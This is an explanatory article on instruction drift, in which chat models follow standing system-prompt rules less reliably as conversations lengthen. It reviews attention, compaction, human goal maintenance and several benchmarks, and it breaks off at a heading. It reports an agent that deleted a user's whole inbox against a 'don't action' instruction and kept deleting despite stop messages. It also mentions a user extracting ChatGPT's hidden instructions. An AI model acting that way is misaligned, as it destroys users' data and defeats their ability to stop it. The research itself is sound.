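# Drift from system-prompt instructions in long contexts and multi-turn conversations

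## Standing instructions in chat models and in people

Instruction drift is the tendency of an AI chatbot to follow an instruction less reliably as a conversation gets longer, even though the instruction is still present and still applies. For example, a teacher might set up a chatbot as an algebra tutor and tell it to help with hints and questions, and never to give the answer. The chatbot follows this rule for 29 exchanges. In the 30th, the student pastes in another equation, no harder than the earlier ones, and the chatbot solves it and writes out the answer. The teacher has not changed the rule, and it was still in the model's input when the model produced that reply.

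The case is invented, but tutors of this kind are widely used. The software developer Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to print the instructions behind its study mode, a setting for learners, and they include the line "Guide users, don't just give answers." OpenAI warns on its help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT* that the mode may still sometimes give a direct answer. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 900 conversations that students and other users had with 35 chatbots set up by teachers in higher education. The chatbots gave an answer too early in 8.6% of the conversations and broke one of the teacher's explicit restrictions in 16.6%. One chatbot gave early answers in about 54% of its 113 conversations.

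These figures show that such lapses are common, but not whether they become more common as a conversation goes on. Liu and colleagues did not break the figures down by turn (one message by one party), and the median conversation had only seven messages. Many of the 900 conversations were also with chatbots that teachers had built to supply information, where there was little reason to hold answers back.

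The teacher's rule is a *standing instruction*, which is meant to hold for the rest of a conversation or task until someone changes or withdraws it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, distinguish this from a one-off request. A request to find a Spanish restaurant is finished once the model has found one, while a request to recommend only Spanish restaurants for the rest of the search applies to every later recommendation. If the user then says that French will do where there is nothing Spanish, the instruction has changed, and a French restaurant may be a correct answer. Zhu and Yuan also require that, each time they test an instruction, at least one possible reply would satisfy it. Otherwise, a breach might only mean that the instruction had become impossible to follow.

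### How an instruction reaches a chat model

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The model writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it, including the earlier part of the reply.

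Training gives the model its general abilities and habits. Anything specific to one conversation, such as the teacher's rule, normally has to reach it as text. The *context window* is the limited stretch of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account when it writes its next token. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, the company's newest Claude models have a window of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Everything in the conversation counts towards this limit, including any documents the user attaches and the model's own replies.

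Standing instructions usually go in the *system prompt*, text placed before the conversation, typically by the developer, that tells the model how to behave throughout. It can be one sentence or many pages. Among the chatbots in real use in the EduWild collection, the median system prompt was 500 words long, or about 670 tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, an early study of drift, that people who write system prompts assume the chatbot will follow them for the whole conversation.

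The system prompt also has more authority than the user's messages. OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a reference page for programmers, specifies that developer or system instructions take precedence over the user's. The teacher's rule therefore still applies when a student writes "just tell me".

The model itself retains nothing of the conversation between replies. OpenAI tells developers that each request to its models is "independent and stateless", and that they can create a conversation by supplying the earlier messages again. In round 1 the tutor's input is the system prompt and the student's first message. Round 2 adds the tutor's first reply and the student's second message. By round 30 the input contains the system prompt, all 29 earlier rounds and, at the end, the newest message.

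Providers have made the procedure more convenient without changing this basic fact. OpenAI can now store the conversation on its own servers so that the developer need not resend it each time, but the company still bills all the earlier tokens as input. Providers can also use caching, which reuses some of the computation on a beginning that has not changed. According to Anthropic's page, caching changes what a developer pays for those tokens but leaves them in the window. The teacher's rule therefore has the same wording in round 30 as in round 1, but more text follows it, much of it written by the model.

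*Attention* is the component that lets a model draw on earlier text. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer design most language models use, defines it as a weighted sum. At each step, the model computes a score for how relevant each token in its context is to the current position. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The model then multiplies the information from each token by its weight and adds up the results. It repeats this in dozens of layers, each with several "attention heads" that compute their own weights.

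Attention weights add up to one, so *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes attention as a fixed budget. Every added token takes a share, leaving less for the others. If a head spread its weight evenly, a system prompt of 670 tokens would receive half of it in a context of 1,340 tokens and one per cent in a context of 67,000.

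Real attention heads do not spread their weight evenly, which limits what one can conclude from the arithmetic. A head can give a short rule a large weight in a very long text if the rule's score is high enough. But a large weight does not always mean that the text matters, because a head must assign all its weight even when no token is useful. Rizwan and colleagues cite a measurement in which a model with 15 billion parameters put 46.7% of its attention on the first token, which is usually a marker with no meaning of its own.

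Some newer designs depart from the fixed budget. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a variant with an extra empty slot that absorbs weight, so the weights on the actual tokens no longer add up to one. Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with a window of one million tokens, replaces ordinary attention in 69 of its 93 layers with a running state of fixed size. The model updates this state with each token, and older content can fade from it. Those layers must carry an instruction forward in compressed form, while the other 24 can still attend to the whole text.

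A conversation can also outgrow the model's context window. Some chat interfaces then drop the oldest messages first. A more careful method is *compaction*, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, Claude writes the summary, and the developer can choose to keep the most recent turns word for word. Anthropic advises developers to write their own instructions for the summary if the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. A rule that a user gave in an early message may therefore survive only as a paraphrase, or disappear. A rule in the system prompt is safer because developers normally resend the system prompt with every request. If the model breaks a rule that has disappeared, the failure is a loss of information and does not count as instruction drift.

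### How people hold on to an instruction

A human tutor who hears the same rule from a supervisor at the start of an afternoon, by contrast, has no record of the words and has to keep the rule in mind while working through the algebra and listening to the student. Psychologists call this *goal maintenance*, which means keeping a goal able to govern behaviour while other things are going on. It depends partly on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep ready for use at once.

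Research on goal maintenance assigns a large role to the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. On the usual account, it helps keep the current goal active so that the goal can prevail over habits and distractions. MacDonald and colleagues used the Stroop task in one experiment, in which people see a colour word such as "red" printed in ink of another colour. Reading the word is a strong habit, and naming the ink takes effort. The experimenters told each person which to do, then waited several seconds before showing the word. *Interactive Effects of Three Core Goal Pursuit Processes on Brain Control Systems* (Berkman, Falk and Lieberman, 2012) reports that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, was active only before the word appeared, when people were holding an instruction but had nothing yet to respond to.

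The link between the dorsolateral region and holding a goal is less clear than one such result suggests. Berkman and colleagues compared periods when people had to remember an instruction with periods when it stayed on the screen. Remembering went with more activity in visual areas and an area that prepares movement, but the dorsolateral region did not stand out.

A person who holds a goal in mind must also act on it at the right time, often with nothing in the surroundings to prompt the action. Cullen, Brennan and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect*, using four simple computer games. Players had five minutes to play each game twice, and had to break off from one game to get to the next. Twelve healthy adults did this in a brain scanner, sometimes choosing when to switch and sometimes waiting for the researcher to tell them. An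 area at the very front of the right prefrontal cortex was more active just before the switches that people chose themselves. Because all twelve played as instructed in both conditions, the scans show that this area is active during the task but not that the task depends on it.

Evidence that a brain region is necessary has to come largely from people with damage to it. *Frontal patients* are people with damage to the frontal lobes, for example from a stroke, a head injury or a tumour. Many can hold a conversation and do well on ordinary intelligence tests, yet have great trouble with tasks such as cooking a meal, where they must keep several aims in mind and switch between them unprompted. Cullen and colleagues note that the consequences can be devastating even when a person's other abilities are nearly intact.

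Cullen and colleagues also gave the four games to 18 people with brain injuries, mostly from a stroke or a bleed. They did not select patients by where the damage was, so this was not strictly a study of frontal patients. The patients completed an average of 5.9 of the eight plays. The number they completed was unrelated to their scores on two tests of reasoning, although the study could have missed a moderate link with so few patients.

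Healthy people also lose track of instructions, particularly under *load*, which is extra demand on the same limited capacity that holds the instruction. An experimenter can create load by adding a second task, such as counting backwards, or by giving people more rules to keep in mind at once. Our human tutor is under load when two students talk at the same time. Load matters for the comparison with models because it is temporary and an experimenter can adjust it, whereas brain damage differs from one patient to the next and usually affects more than one function.

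### Carried in memory or still in view

The basic difference is that a person has to remember an instruction, while a model usually still has its exact words in the context window. Anthropic's documentation calls the context window a "working memory", and both do hold the information available for the current task. But human working memory holds very little and loses it easily, whereas a context window can hold the text of several novels word for word.

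Forgetting is the obvious first guess when a person breaks a rule hours after hearing it, but it is an unlikely explanation when a model breaks a rule that is still in its context, and tests support this. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), seven models developed research proposals under fixed constraints. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model what the constraints were. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, and in many runs the proposal broke a constraint that the model had just restated correctly. Zhu and Yuan also used copied conversations and found that the model could still state the rule in 88.6% of the failures they observed. One weak model accounted for many of those failures, but the figure was still 84.4% without it.

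A correct restatement of a rule is weaker evidence of memory in a model than in a person. A person who can repeat the rule an hour later has remembered it, but a model can copy it from the text in its context window. Kruthof therefore writes that the probe "does not test memory". The probe does show that the rule was available to the model when the model departed from it. It is unclear why a model follows an available rule in the early rounds and then stops. Kruthof's conversations reveal little about the effect of length, because they had only six turns and the user kept pressing for changes in most of them.

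People, like chat models, can fail to follow an instruction that is in view. In an experiment by Berkman and colleagues, 31 adults pushed or pulled a lever when certain letters appeared, and had to hold still for the letter X. The word "push" or "pull" stayed in the corner of the screen for half of the time, and participants had to remember it for the other half. They wrongly responded to the X in 4.9% of cases with the word displayed and 4.6% with it hidden, and they were equally fast. The memory test was easy, with one word to retain for little more than a minute, and the errors counted were failures to hold back, not confusions of push with pull.

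The main reason to compare chat models with people is that psychologists have long studied people who break a rule they understood and can still state, a failure known as goal neglect, and have worked out ways to tell it apart from forgetting. Many of their methods carry over to chat models. A researcher can leave the instruction in view or remove it, add a reminder just before the instruction applies, or give the model more to do at once, then count how often the model follows the instruction.

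Such experiments compare behaviour, and similar behaviour can have quite different causes. A transformer has no frontal lobes that could be injured, and a break between messages doesn't affect it as it would a person. In the EduWild collection, 12.4% of end users' conversations resumed after a break of more than half an hour. A student may have forgotten part of the lesson by then, but unless the software adds the time of day, the model acting as tutor receives the same input as if there had been no break.

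## What instruction drift is and how it was first measured

The algebra tutor's lapse in round 30 does not by itself show instruction drift. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of breaking a rule in each reply, however long the conversation gets. If lapses are independent, the chance of keeping the rule for 30 replies in a row is 0.97^30, or about 40%. Roughly 60% of 30-round conversations will contain at least one lapse, even though the model is just as reliable in round 30 as in round 1.

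Drift is a change in a rate. What falls as the conversation or context grows is *adherence*, the share of replies that satisfy a standing instruction which is in force and applies. If 95 out of 100 tutors withhold the answer in round 1 and only 70 do so in round 30, adherence has fallen by 25 percentage points. Before calling that fall drift, a researcher has to establish that:

- the model followed the instruction at first;
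- the text of the instruction is still in the context;
- nobody entitled to change or withdraw the instruction has done so;
- the instruction applies to the request that the researcher uses as a test;
- the model follows the instruction less often later on.

### Borderline cases

The easiest case to exclude is one where the conversation outgrew the context window and the rule was cut off. This does not happen by default with OpenAI's models, according to company documentation quoted in *Conversations API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. A request that is too long fails with an error, and the software drops the oldest items only if the developer has turned on automatic truncation.

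Compaction can remove an instruction less visibly. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described an accident with an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software. Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but that the agent then deleted Yue's entire real inbox. According to Yue's account, which Willison reproduced, the real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost in the process. If Yue's explanation is right, the agent stopped following the instruction because it no longer had it, although to the user this looks just like drift.

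Yue also sent the agent several messages telling it to stop, but it kept deleting. Compaction doesn't explain this well, because the messages were new. This isn't drift either, because the agent never followed them.

It can be hard to tell whether an instruction survived compaction. OpenAI replaces the older context with an encrypted item that its documentation calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so a developer cannot read it to check for the instruction. The developer can still ask the model to state its instructions, as Kruthof did, but a wrong answer could have causes other than a lost instruction.

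Some instructions fail from the start, often because they are unclear. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) compares two system prompts in simulations where models managed a budget and a stock portfolio. Only one prompt stated that the model had to use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held. GPT-5-Mini fell short of the goal under the vaguer prompt and met it consistently under the explicit one. Most of the other models did about equally well with both, or slightly better with the explicit prompt. Some of GPT-5-Mini's apparent drift was therefore a misunderstanding that clearer wording could fix.

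A test late in a conversation can show drift only if there is an earlier one to compare it with. Kruthof defines "constraint drift" as a decline over turns, but scores a model as non-compliant if its final proposal stretches or violates any fixed constraint. A model that ignored a constraint from its first proposal onwards would also be scored as non-compliant. Kruthof's experiment did include two useful comparisons, a single-turn version of the task and a six-turn version in which the user only says "Continue." The single-turn version shows how well a model does before it can drift, and the six-turn version adds turns without adding demands.

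An instruction may also no longer apply. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes a task in which the user first asks for exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, in 100–200 words. The user then asks for something slightly more conversational, and later for a personal anecdote. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, a later instruction normally overrides an earlier one from the same party, so a model that drops the formal tone to add the anecdote has not failed. However, the experiment's system prompt told the model that consistency and adherence to the rules mattered more than creativity, so a reader could reasonably think that either the earlier or the later instruction should have taken precedence.

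Other instructions stay in force throughout but apply only occasionally. For example, one instruction in Li and colleagues' test set tells a model to suggest the Harry Potter books if anyone asks it for a book recommendation. A reply about the weather that leaves out Harry Potter shouldn't be counted as a success or a failure, because the instruction doesn't apply to it. Li and colleagues paired the instruction with the question "What's a book you recommend?" so that it would apply whenever they tested it.

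### Early figures from Meta

Li and colleagues carried out the first study devoted to measuring drift, but Meta had already published some figures in *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on the chat model of that name. The paper reports that early versions "tended to forget the initial instruction after a few turns". Human evaluators gave the model a hobby or a public figure's identity in the first message and later asked questions about it, such as "What is your favorite hobby?" The model answered correctly every time at turn 2, 10% of the time at turn 4, and never at turn 6.

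Meta largely fixed this with a training method called Ghost Attention. The developers attached the instruction to every user message in a set of conversations and had the model write replies. They then deleted the instruction from all messages but the first and trained the model on the final reply in each conversation. The model learned to reply as if the user had just repeated the instruction. After this training, it answered all the evaluators' questions correctly through turn 20, the last turn tested.

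The evaluators' questions covered only hobbies and public figures, which the training also covered. The questions also tested whether the model could report something about itself when asked, which is easier than obeying a rule that nobody has mentioned for several rounds.

### How Li and colleagues measured drift

To measure drift, researchers need many conversations that are long enough and similar enough to compare. Li and colleagues generated them with *self-chat*, in which two copies of one model talk to each other. Each copy has its own system prompt and sees the other's messages but not the other's prompt. One copy plays the user, and the experimenters test the other.

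For example, the copy under test might have the system prompt "Mention Tokyo in every response," and the copy playing the user might have an instruction to write entirely in capital letters. Both prompts come from the study's collection. The two copies then talk for eight rounds, or 16 messages.

In each round, the experimenters replace the user's next message with a *probe question*. For the Tokyo instruction, the question is "What do you do in London as a tourist?" A short program can check whether the model's reply contains the word "Tokyo". A reply about London would not normally mention Tokyo, so a model that has stopped following the instruction is unlikely to pass by chance. The main conversation then continues with the user's original message, without the probe question or its reply.

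A test question put to a copy of the conversation in this way is called a *forked probe*. If the probe stayed in the conversation, the model's answer about Tokyo could serve as a reminder in the next round. The probe also stays the same from round to round, so harder questions can't explain a falling score.

The collection has 100 system prompts in five categories. Some set a format, such as answering in exactly ten words. Others give the model a character, such as a cat that can only meow and purr, or a fact to maintain, such as that its name is Alexander. Many of the prompts are tested with the London question, and others have their own probe, such as asking what 1+1 equals when the instruction is to answer mathematical questions wrongly. Each prompt also has its own scoring program, which uses common software packages and doesn't rely on another language model's judgement, so the scores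 are easy to reproduce.

Using one question for so many instructions was a weakness, because a model might handle a question about London unusually well or badly. The public version of the benchmark, Naomibas's *llm-system-prompts-benchmark*, was later updated with a note to draw probes at random instead.

A model of that period would probably have failed "Never use the letter 'e' in your response" in round 1, so its score on that instruction would have had little room to fall. Including such prompts makes the average decline smaller than the decline for instructions the model could follow at first.

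### What they found

Li and colleagues ran 200 conversations with randomly chosen pairs of system prompts. They mainly tested LLaMA2-chat-70B, the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, and reported that its adherence to instructions declined significantly within eight rounds. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 followed its instructions better under the same procedure, but its score still fell by 10%.

The result for Llama seems to conflict with Meta's perfect scores at turn 20, especially since the released model had presumably been through Ghost Attention training, but the two tests were very different. Meta had people check a few familiar kinds of fact, while Li and colleagues tested a wide range of rules and gave the model a conversation partner with its own instruction.

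Li and colleagues also scored the model on the instruction they had given its partner, and found that the model increasingly followed it. In the illustration, the copy that should mention Tokyo would begin to write in capital letters. Its own system prompt contained nothing about capitals, so they could only have come from its partner's messages.

This raised the possibility that the model was only imitating a partner with a strong style. Li and colleagues ran a control with an empty system prompt for the partner, so the partner wrote in the model's ordinary style. The model still drifted from its own instruction, so drift does not require a competing instruction, though one may make it worse.

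In a smaller test with five of the system prompts, Li and colleagues repeated the system prompt before some of the user's messages, and LLaMA2-chat-70B followed it better, especially in the later rounds. The repetitions used up much of the context window, and repeating the prompt more often lowered the model's score on a standard test of general knowledge. But the improvement shows that in the later rounds the model could still follow instructions it had been failing to follow. Li and colleagues suggested that the model's attention to the system prompt weakens as the conversation grows, and supported this with measurements of attention.

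### What self-chat leaves open

Even with an empty system prompt, the partner in these conversations was a language model, and a person might have had a different effect. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) argue that people steady a conversation by correcting a chatbot that steps out of its role. They had pairs of AI agents negotiate over hotel rooms, cars and supplies, and looked for cases where one agent began to speak or act for the other side. In one conversation, the customer's agent offered packages as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted one of them, whereas a human clerk would probably have questioned the switch.

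Depending on the model, this happened in 5% to 70% of the negotiations that ended in a deal. GPT-5 had some of the lowest rates, at 2–10% depending on what the agents were negotiating over, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest, at 64–73%. On average, the first sign came at turn 7.6, in conversations that often ended before turn 10. A language model scored the conversations and agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of the 150 they checked.

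These results suggest that models newer than those Li and colleagues tested still tend to take on a partner's role. They don't establish that human partners prevent this, because Shekkizhar and colleagues ran no conversations with people. If they are right that human partners have a steadying effect, self-chat exaggerates the drift that the algebra tutor would show with real students.

Eight rounds is also a short conversation by current standards. Li and colleagues' experiment stopped there, so it can't show whether adherence would have levelled off or kept falling. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites them for the finding that drift occurs "within as few as eight rounds", which could give the impression that something happens at that point. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, note that programmers now use models in sessions lasting hours, with thousands of turns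 and repeated compaction. They found that a model's manner could shift over such sessions in ways that studies of short dialogues had largely missed.

Both models that Li and colleagues tested are obsolete, so the size of the decline they measured is only of historical interest. But *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Robinette et al., 2026) found that models of several other architectures also complied less with instructions as conversations grew longer.

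## Format and content rules over long conversations

Since Li and colleagues' eight-round study, researchers have tested longer conversations, which better show whether adherence falls steadily, settles after an early drop or collapses suddenly. Most of these tests use explicit rules about the form or wording of a reply, because compliance with them is easy to score.

Multi-IF (2024), an early benchmark, has only three rounds per dialogue. According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), it contains 4,501 dialogues in eight languages, made by extending single-message tasks from an older English test. Each dialogue adds new instructions as it proceeds, so the benchmark mainly tests how well a model copes with changing demands. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used questions about images over as many as 20 turns, and the average score fell from 0.81 to 0.64, but it also added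 instructions during the conversation.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested models on summarising a set of documents in at most 300 words. The models largely kept to the limit when everything arrived in one message, but often exceeded it when the same documents arrived over several messages.

### Fifty rounds in SEQUOR

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,400 conversations with 50 rounds each (the paper calls them turns). Its rules come from a public collection of a million chats between people and language models in 2023. Each rule had to pass three filters. It had to make sense for at least 70% of a sample of questions. Models that had not been given the rule had to break it at least 70% of the time, which excludes rules like "Answer in proper English." Finally, three judge models had to agree at least 70% of the time on whether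 a reply followed it. The 1,446 remaining rules include "Communicate completely in Dutch", "Don't use the word 'and'" and "Always say 'Thank you for asking' at the end."

These rules concern language, style, format and numbers, such as word limits. Canaverde and colleagues left out rules about what a reply should discuss, partly because such rules apply to fewer conversations. The algebra tutor's rule against giving answers is closer to the rules they left out, so the results may not apply to it.

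The questions come from 200 invented people, who each ask 50 questions about their day. No question depends on the answer to an earlier one. The user states the rule in the first message, with wording such as "In all your responses, make sure to adhere to this rule", so it is clearly a standing instruction, although it isn't in the system prompt. The same questions then run under five schedules:

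- one rule for the whole conversation;
- three rules from the start;
- one rule, which the user replaces every five or ten rounds;
- one rule at first, with a second and a third added at intervals of five or ten rounds;
- a random mixture of additions and replacements.

A reply counts as a success only if it satisfies every rule in force. Canaverde and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and one commercial model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The table shows how many percentage points the share of successful replies fell between round 1 and round 50.

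| Schedule | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule throughout | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Three rules from the start | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| One rule, replaced every 10 rounds | 22.7 | 11.5 |
| Rules added every 10 rounds, up to three | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| Random additions and replacements | 27.2 | 9.0 |

For rules added one by one, the paper's text gives an average drop of 63 points, which probably combines the five-round and ten-round versions.

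The abstract reports much smaller drops: "exceeding 11%" for one rule, over 40% for several, and more than 9% for random changes. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but these numbers are close to those for Gemini, the best model overall. They are best read as minimums, since the typical loss with one rule is more than double the 11% in the abstract.

Gemini ranked first on accuracy, but it did not always have the smallest drop. GLM-4.7-Flash lost only 4.5 points with one rule. Yet only Gemini and the largest Qwen model stayed above 70% throughout the random schedule, so a small drop doesn't necessarily mean high adherence. Gemma3-4B, one of the smallest models, lost 54.5 points with one rule and 93.5 with added rules. The list includes no flagship commercial models, which may well do better.

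Much of the 63-point average drop for added rules could come from the scoring. Suppose adherence to any single rule falls from 90% to 64% over the conversation, and a model keeps or breaks each rule independently. The chance of keeping three rules at once then falls from 73% (0.9³) to 26% (0.64³), a drop of 47 points if all three are given at the start. If the rules are added one by one, the drop is 64 points, from 90% to 26%, because the first round has one rule to satisfy and the last has three. The 90% starting level is invented, but the example shows that a drop of this size can occur even if adding rules causes no special difficulty.

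A fairer comparison of the schedules uses only rounds where both have three rules in force. When rules were added during the conversation, accuracy fell below that for three rules given together as soon as the third rule arrived, in round 11 or 21 depending on the interval. So the timing of the rules seems to matter as well as their number. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that even within a single message, models follow instructions less well as the number of instructions increases.

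In a test on replies written to follow or break a rule, the judge model correctly identified 98.8% of the breaches but only 88.3% of the compliant replies. The scores therefore understate adherence, particularly with three rules. If the judge's errors were independent, it would pass a reply that followed all three rules only about 69% of the time. These errors are unlikely to have caused the decline, because the judge scored each reply separately and by the same method in every round.

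### Whether the models still had the rule

Canaverde and colleagues report that some models ran out of context "in certain cases". When this happened, they used a sliding window, which keeps the recent part of the conversation and drops the oldest. If one rule applied to the whole conversation, the message containing it would be dropped first.

Losing early messages can make a model's replies worse. In *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of shortening conversations of more than 60 turns. A model that saw only the five most recent exchanges scored 5.03 out of 10 for reply quality, against 6.32 with the full history.

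GPT-oss-120B was the model most exposed to this problem in SEQUOR. Its conversations with one rule averaged 95,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 50,000, and most of the tested models had context windows of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. A conversation one standard deviation above the average would have 145,000 tokens, too many for the smallest of those windows. Some of the model's 35.5-point drop may therefore come from lost information rather than drift.

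But the sliding window cannot explain the general decline. Gemma3-4B had the largest drop with one rule, even though its conversations averaged only 27,000 tokens. In the random schedule, the average drop was still 27 points, although the user had stated every rule in force within the previous 15 rounds. GPT-oss-120B lost 41 points in that schedule, more than with one rule.

### What happens when the user replaces a rule

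Each time the user replaced the rule, average accuracy returned to about its round 1 level, even as late as round 41. It then fell again, often faster than it had after round 1. When the rule changed every ten rounds, the last replacement came in round 41, so the 22.7-point drop measured in round 50 must have happened in about nine rounds. With a single rule for the whole conversation, accuracy took 49 rounds to fall 26 points.

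In round 41 the models could follow a rule they had just received, although the context was near its longest. This recovery rules out the simplest explanation, that a long conversation makes a model worse at following instructions of any kind. The models have trouble with rules that the user stated some time ago. SEQUOR doesn't show whether the cause is the rule's distance from the latest message or the content of the text in between.

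The faster fall suggests that the intervening text matters. Early in a conversation, the model has few previous replies to imitate. By round 41, its context holds 40 replies that it wrote under other rules, and it may be imitating those.

### The influence of earlier replies

*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tests that influence directly with 28 rules, including some about content, such as never using certain words. Half of the test questions are designed to make the model break the rule. For example, one rule states that the password is "green" and that the model must never use the word, and the test question is "What color is grass on a sunny day?"

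Robinette and colleagues filled the conversations with trivia questions and answers or everyday dialogue, rather than letting the models write the earlier replies. They prepared three versions of each conversation, in which the earlier replies all followed the rule, all broke it, or were left unchanged. The model under test then answered one final question, after a total of 10, 25 or 50 rounds.

All four models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family, followed the rule most often when the earlier replies had followed it and very rarely when the earlier replies had broken it. This effect grew with the length of the conversation. The earlier replies generally mattered more than whether the user had stated the rule once, in every message or not at all. The two smaller models followed even an unstated rule if the earlier replies had followed it.

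If one lapse makes the next more likely, a conversation could go from near-perfect adherence to almost none within a few rounds. When these sudden drops come at different times in different conversations, the average still falls smoothly. The averages in SEQUOR therefore don't show whether a typical conversation deteriorates gradually or suddenly.

A further experiment placed a single rule-breaking reply five rounds before the test question, in conversations where every earlier reply had followed the rule. The older Gemma 7B passed 55–58% of the tests at every conversation length. Gemma2 27B passed 74% after 10 rounds, 34% after 25 and 32% after 50. Almost all of that drop was on style rules such as "Respond using bullet points", where its score fell from 84% to 9% and then 2%. On rules classed as security or alignment, mostly bans on particular words, it scored 65%, 55% and 58%. This may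 be because a style rule requires the model to do something unusual in every reply, while an ordinary reply often avoids a forbidden word anyway.

It isn't clear that the single lapse caused the fall. If the model were only imitating earlier replies, it should have done better in the longer conversations, which had more good examples before the lapse. Gemma2 27B also did better after everyday dialogue with unaltered replies than after trivia that followed the rule throughout. The trivia conversations contain about 1.7 times as many tokens, and for this model the amount of text may have mattered more than the example of earlier replies.

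Repeating the rule whenever the model broke it brought Gemma2 27B back to 76–79% at all three lengths. The paper's best result, an improvement of "up to 79%", came from changing how the model computes attention so that the instruction has its own share. That figure is a relative gain, with average compliance rising 37 percentage points, from 46% to 83%. The same change reduced Gemma 7B's average from 57% to 41%, mainly because the model often failed to give a proper answer.

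All of these models are old, and the users' messages contained the rules, as in SEQUOR. Robinette and colleagues did not test system prompts.

### Voice agents in longer conversations

*IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models with instructions in the system prompt. The models act as voice agents that take a customer through a procedure, such as an insurance claim, and have to resume it after an interruption. The benchmark has 45 scripted conversations, which average 30 messages each and contain 428 interruptions in total. After each interruption, a judge model compares the tested model's response with one from GPT-4o Audio, an older OpenAI model, and chooses the one that better advances the procedure.

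Tang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each of 26 model configurations to measure how the chance of winning a comparison changed with each additional user message. The slope was negative for 24 of them. It averaged −0.053 log-odds per message for open-weight models and −0.016 for commercial ones. The effect on the win rate depends on the starting point. A model that wins half of its comparisons at first would win about 31% after 15 more user messages at the open-weight average, and about 44% at the commercial average.

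GPT Realtime 2 and GPT Realtime 1.5, both from OpenAI, were the only models whose slopes were not negative. These two may still have declined over a conversation, because the score is relative to GPT-4o Audio. If GPT-4o Audio also got worse, a model that declined at the same rate would show a flat slope, and the other slopes would understate the real decline. The test also covers more than adherence, since a response can lose for handling the customer's interruption badly.

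### The argument that drift levels off

Some tests show little decline on average; the curve in StateTrack-Bench, another benchmark of standing instructions, is nearly flat. *Drift No More?* proposes that, in general, a model drifts from its instructions up to a certain level and then fluctuates around that level, so longer conversations don't make the drift worse.

The study doesn't measure adherence directly. In each round it compares the probabilities that the tested model gives to possible next tokens with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which has the same conversation and the original goal. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two distributions are identical:

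D_t = Σ q_t(y) log [q_t(y) / p_t(y)]

Here q_t(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to token y in round t, and p_t(y) is the reference model's. The paper then describes how the divergence changes from one round to the next:

D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

g_t(D_t) is the systematic tendency to drift or recover at the current level of divergence, η_t is random noise no larger than ε, and δ_t is the effect of a reminder. The equilibrium, D\*, is the level at which the expected change is zero. If g_t is negative above D\* and positive below it, the divergence tends to return to D\* after a disturbance.

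To estimate the equilibrium, the study plots each change in divergence (ΔD) against the level just before it (D) and fits a straight line, ΔD = a + bD. A negative slope b means that divergence tends to fall after high values, which the paper interprets as a restoring force. The estimated equilibrium is −a/b, where the line crosses zero. The fits below come from an eight-round rewriting task in which the user also made requests that conflicted with the original rules. R² is the share of the variation in ΔD that the line accounts for.

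| Model | Condition | Slope b | R² | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No reminders | −0.957 | 0.494 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reminders | −1.250 | 0.626 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No reminders | −1.049 | 0.494 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Reminders | −1.007 | 0.278 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No reminders | −1.432 | 0.723 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reminders | −2.444 | 0.538 | 17.6 |

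The paper concludes that reminders consistently lower the equilibrium, but its own estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rises from 14.8 to 15.7.

The evidence for reminders is better in the study's simulated shopping and airline conversations, where language models played customers with a fixed goal. Restating the goal in rounds 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence of three models by 6–12%, and a judge model's ratings of how well they kept to the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a separate table lists much smaller divergences for the two Llama models, with reductions of 31% and 16%, but both tables show that divergence fell.

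### Problems with the equilibrium argument

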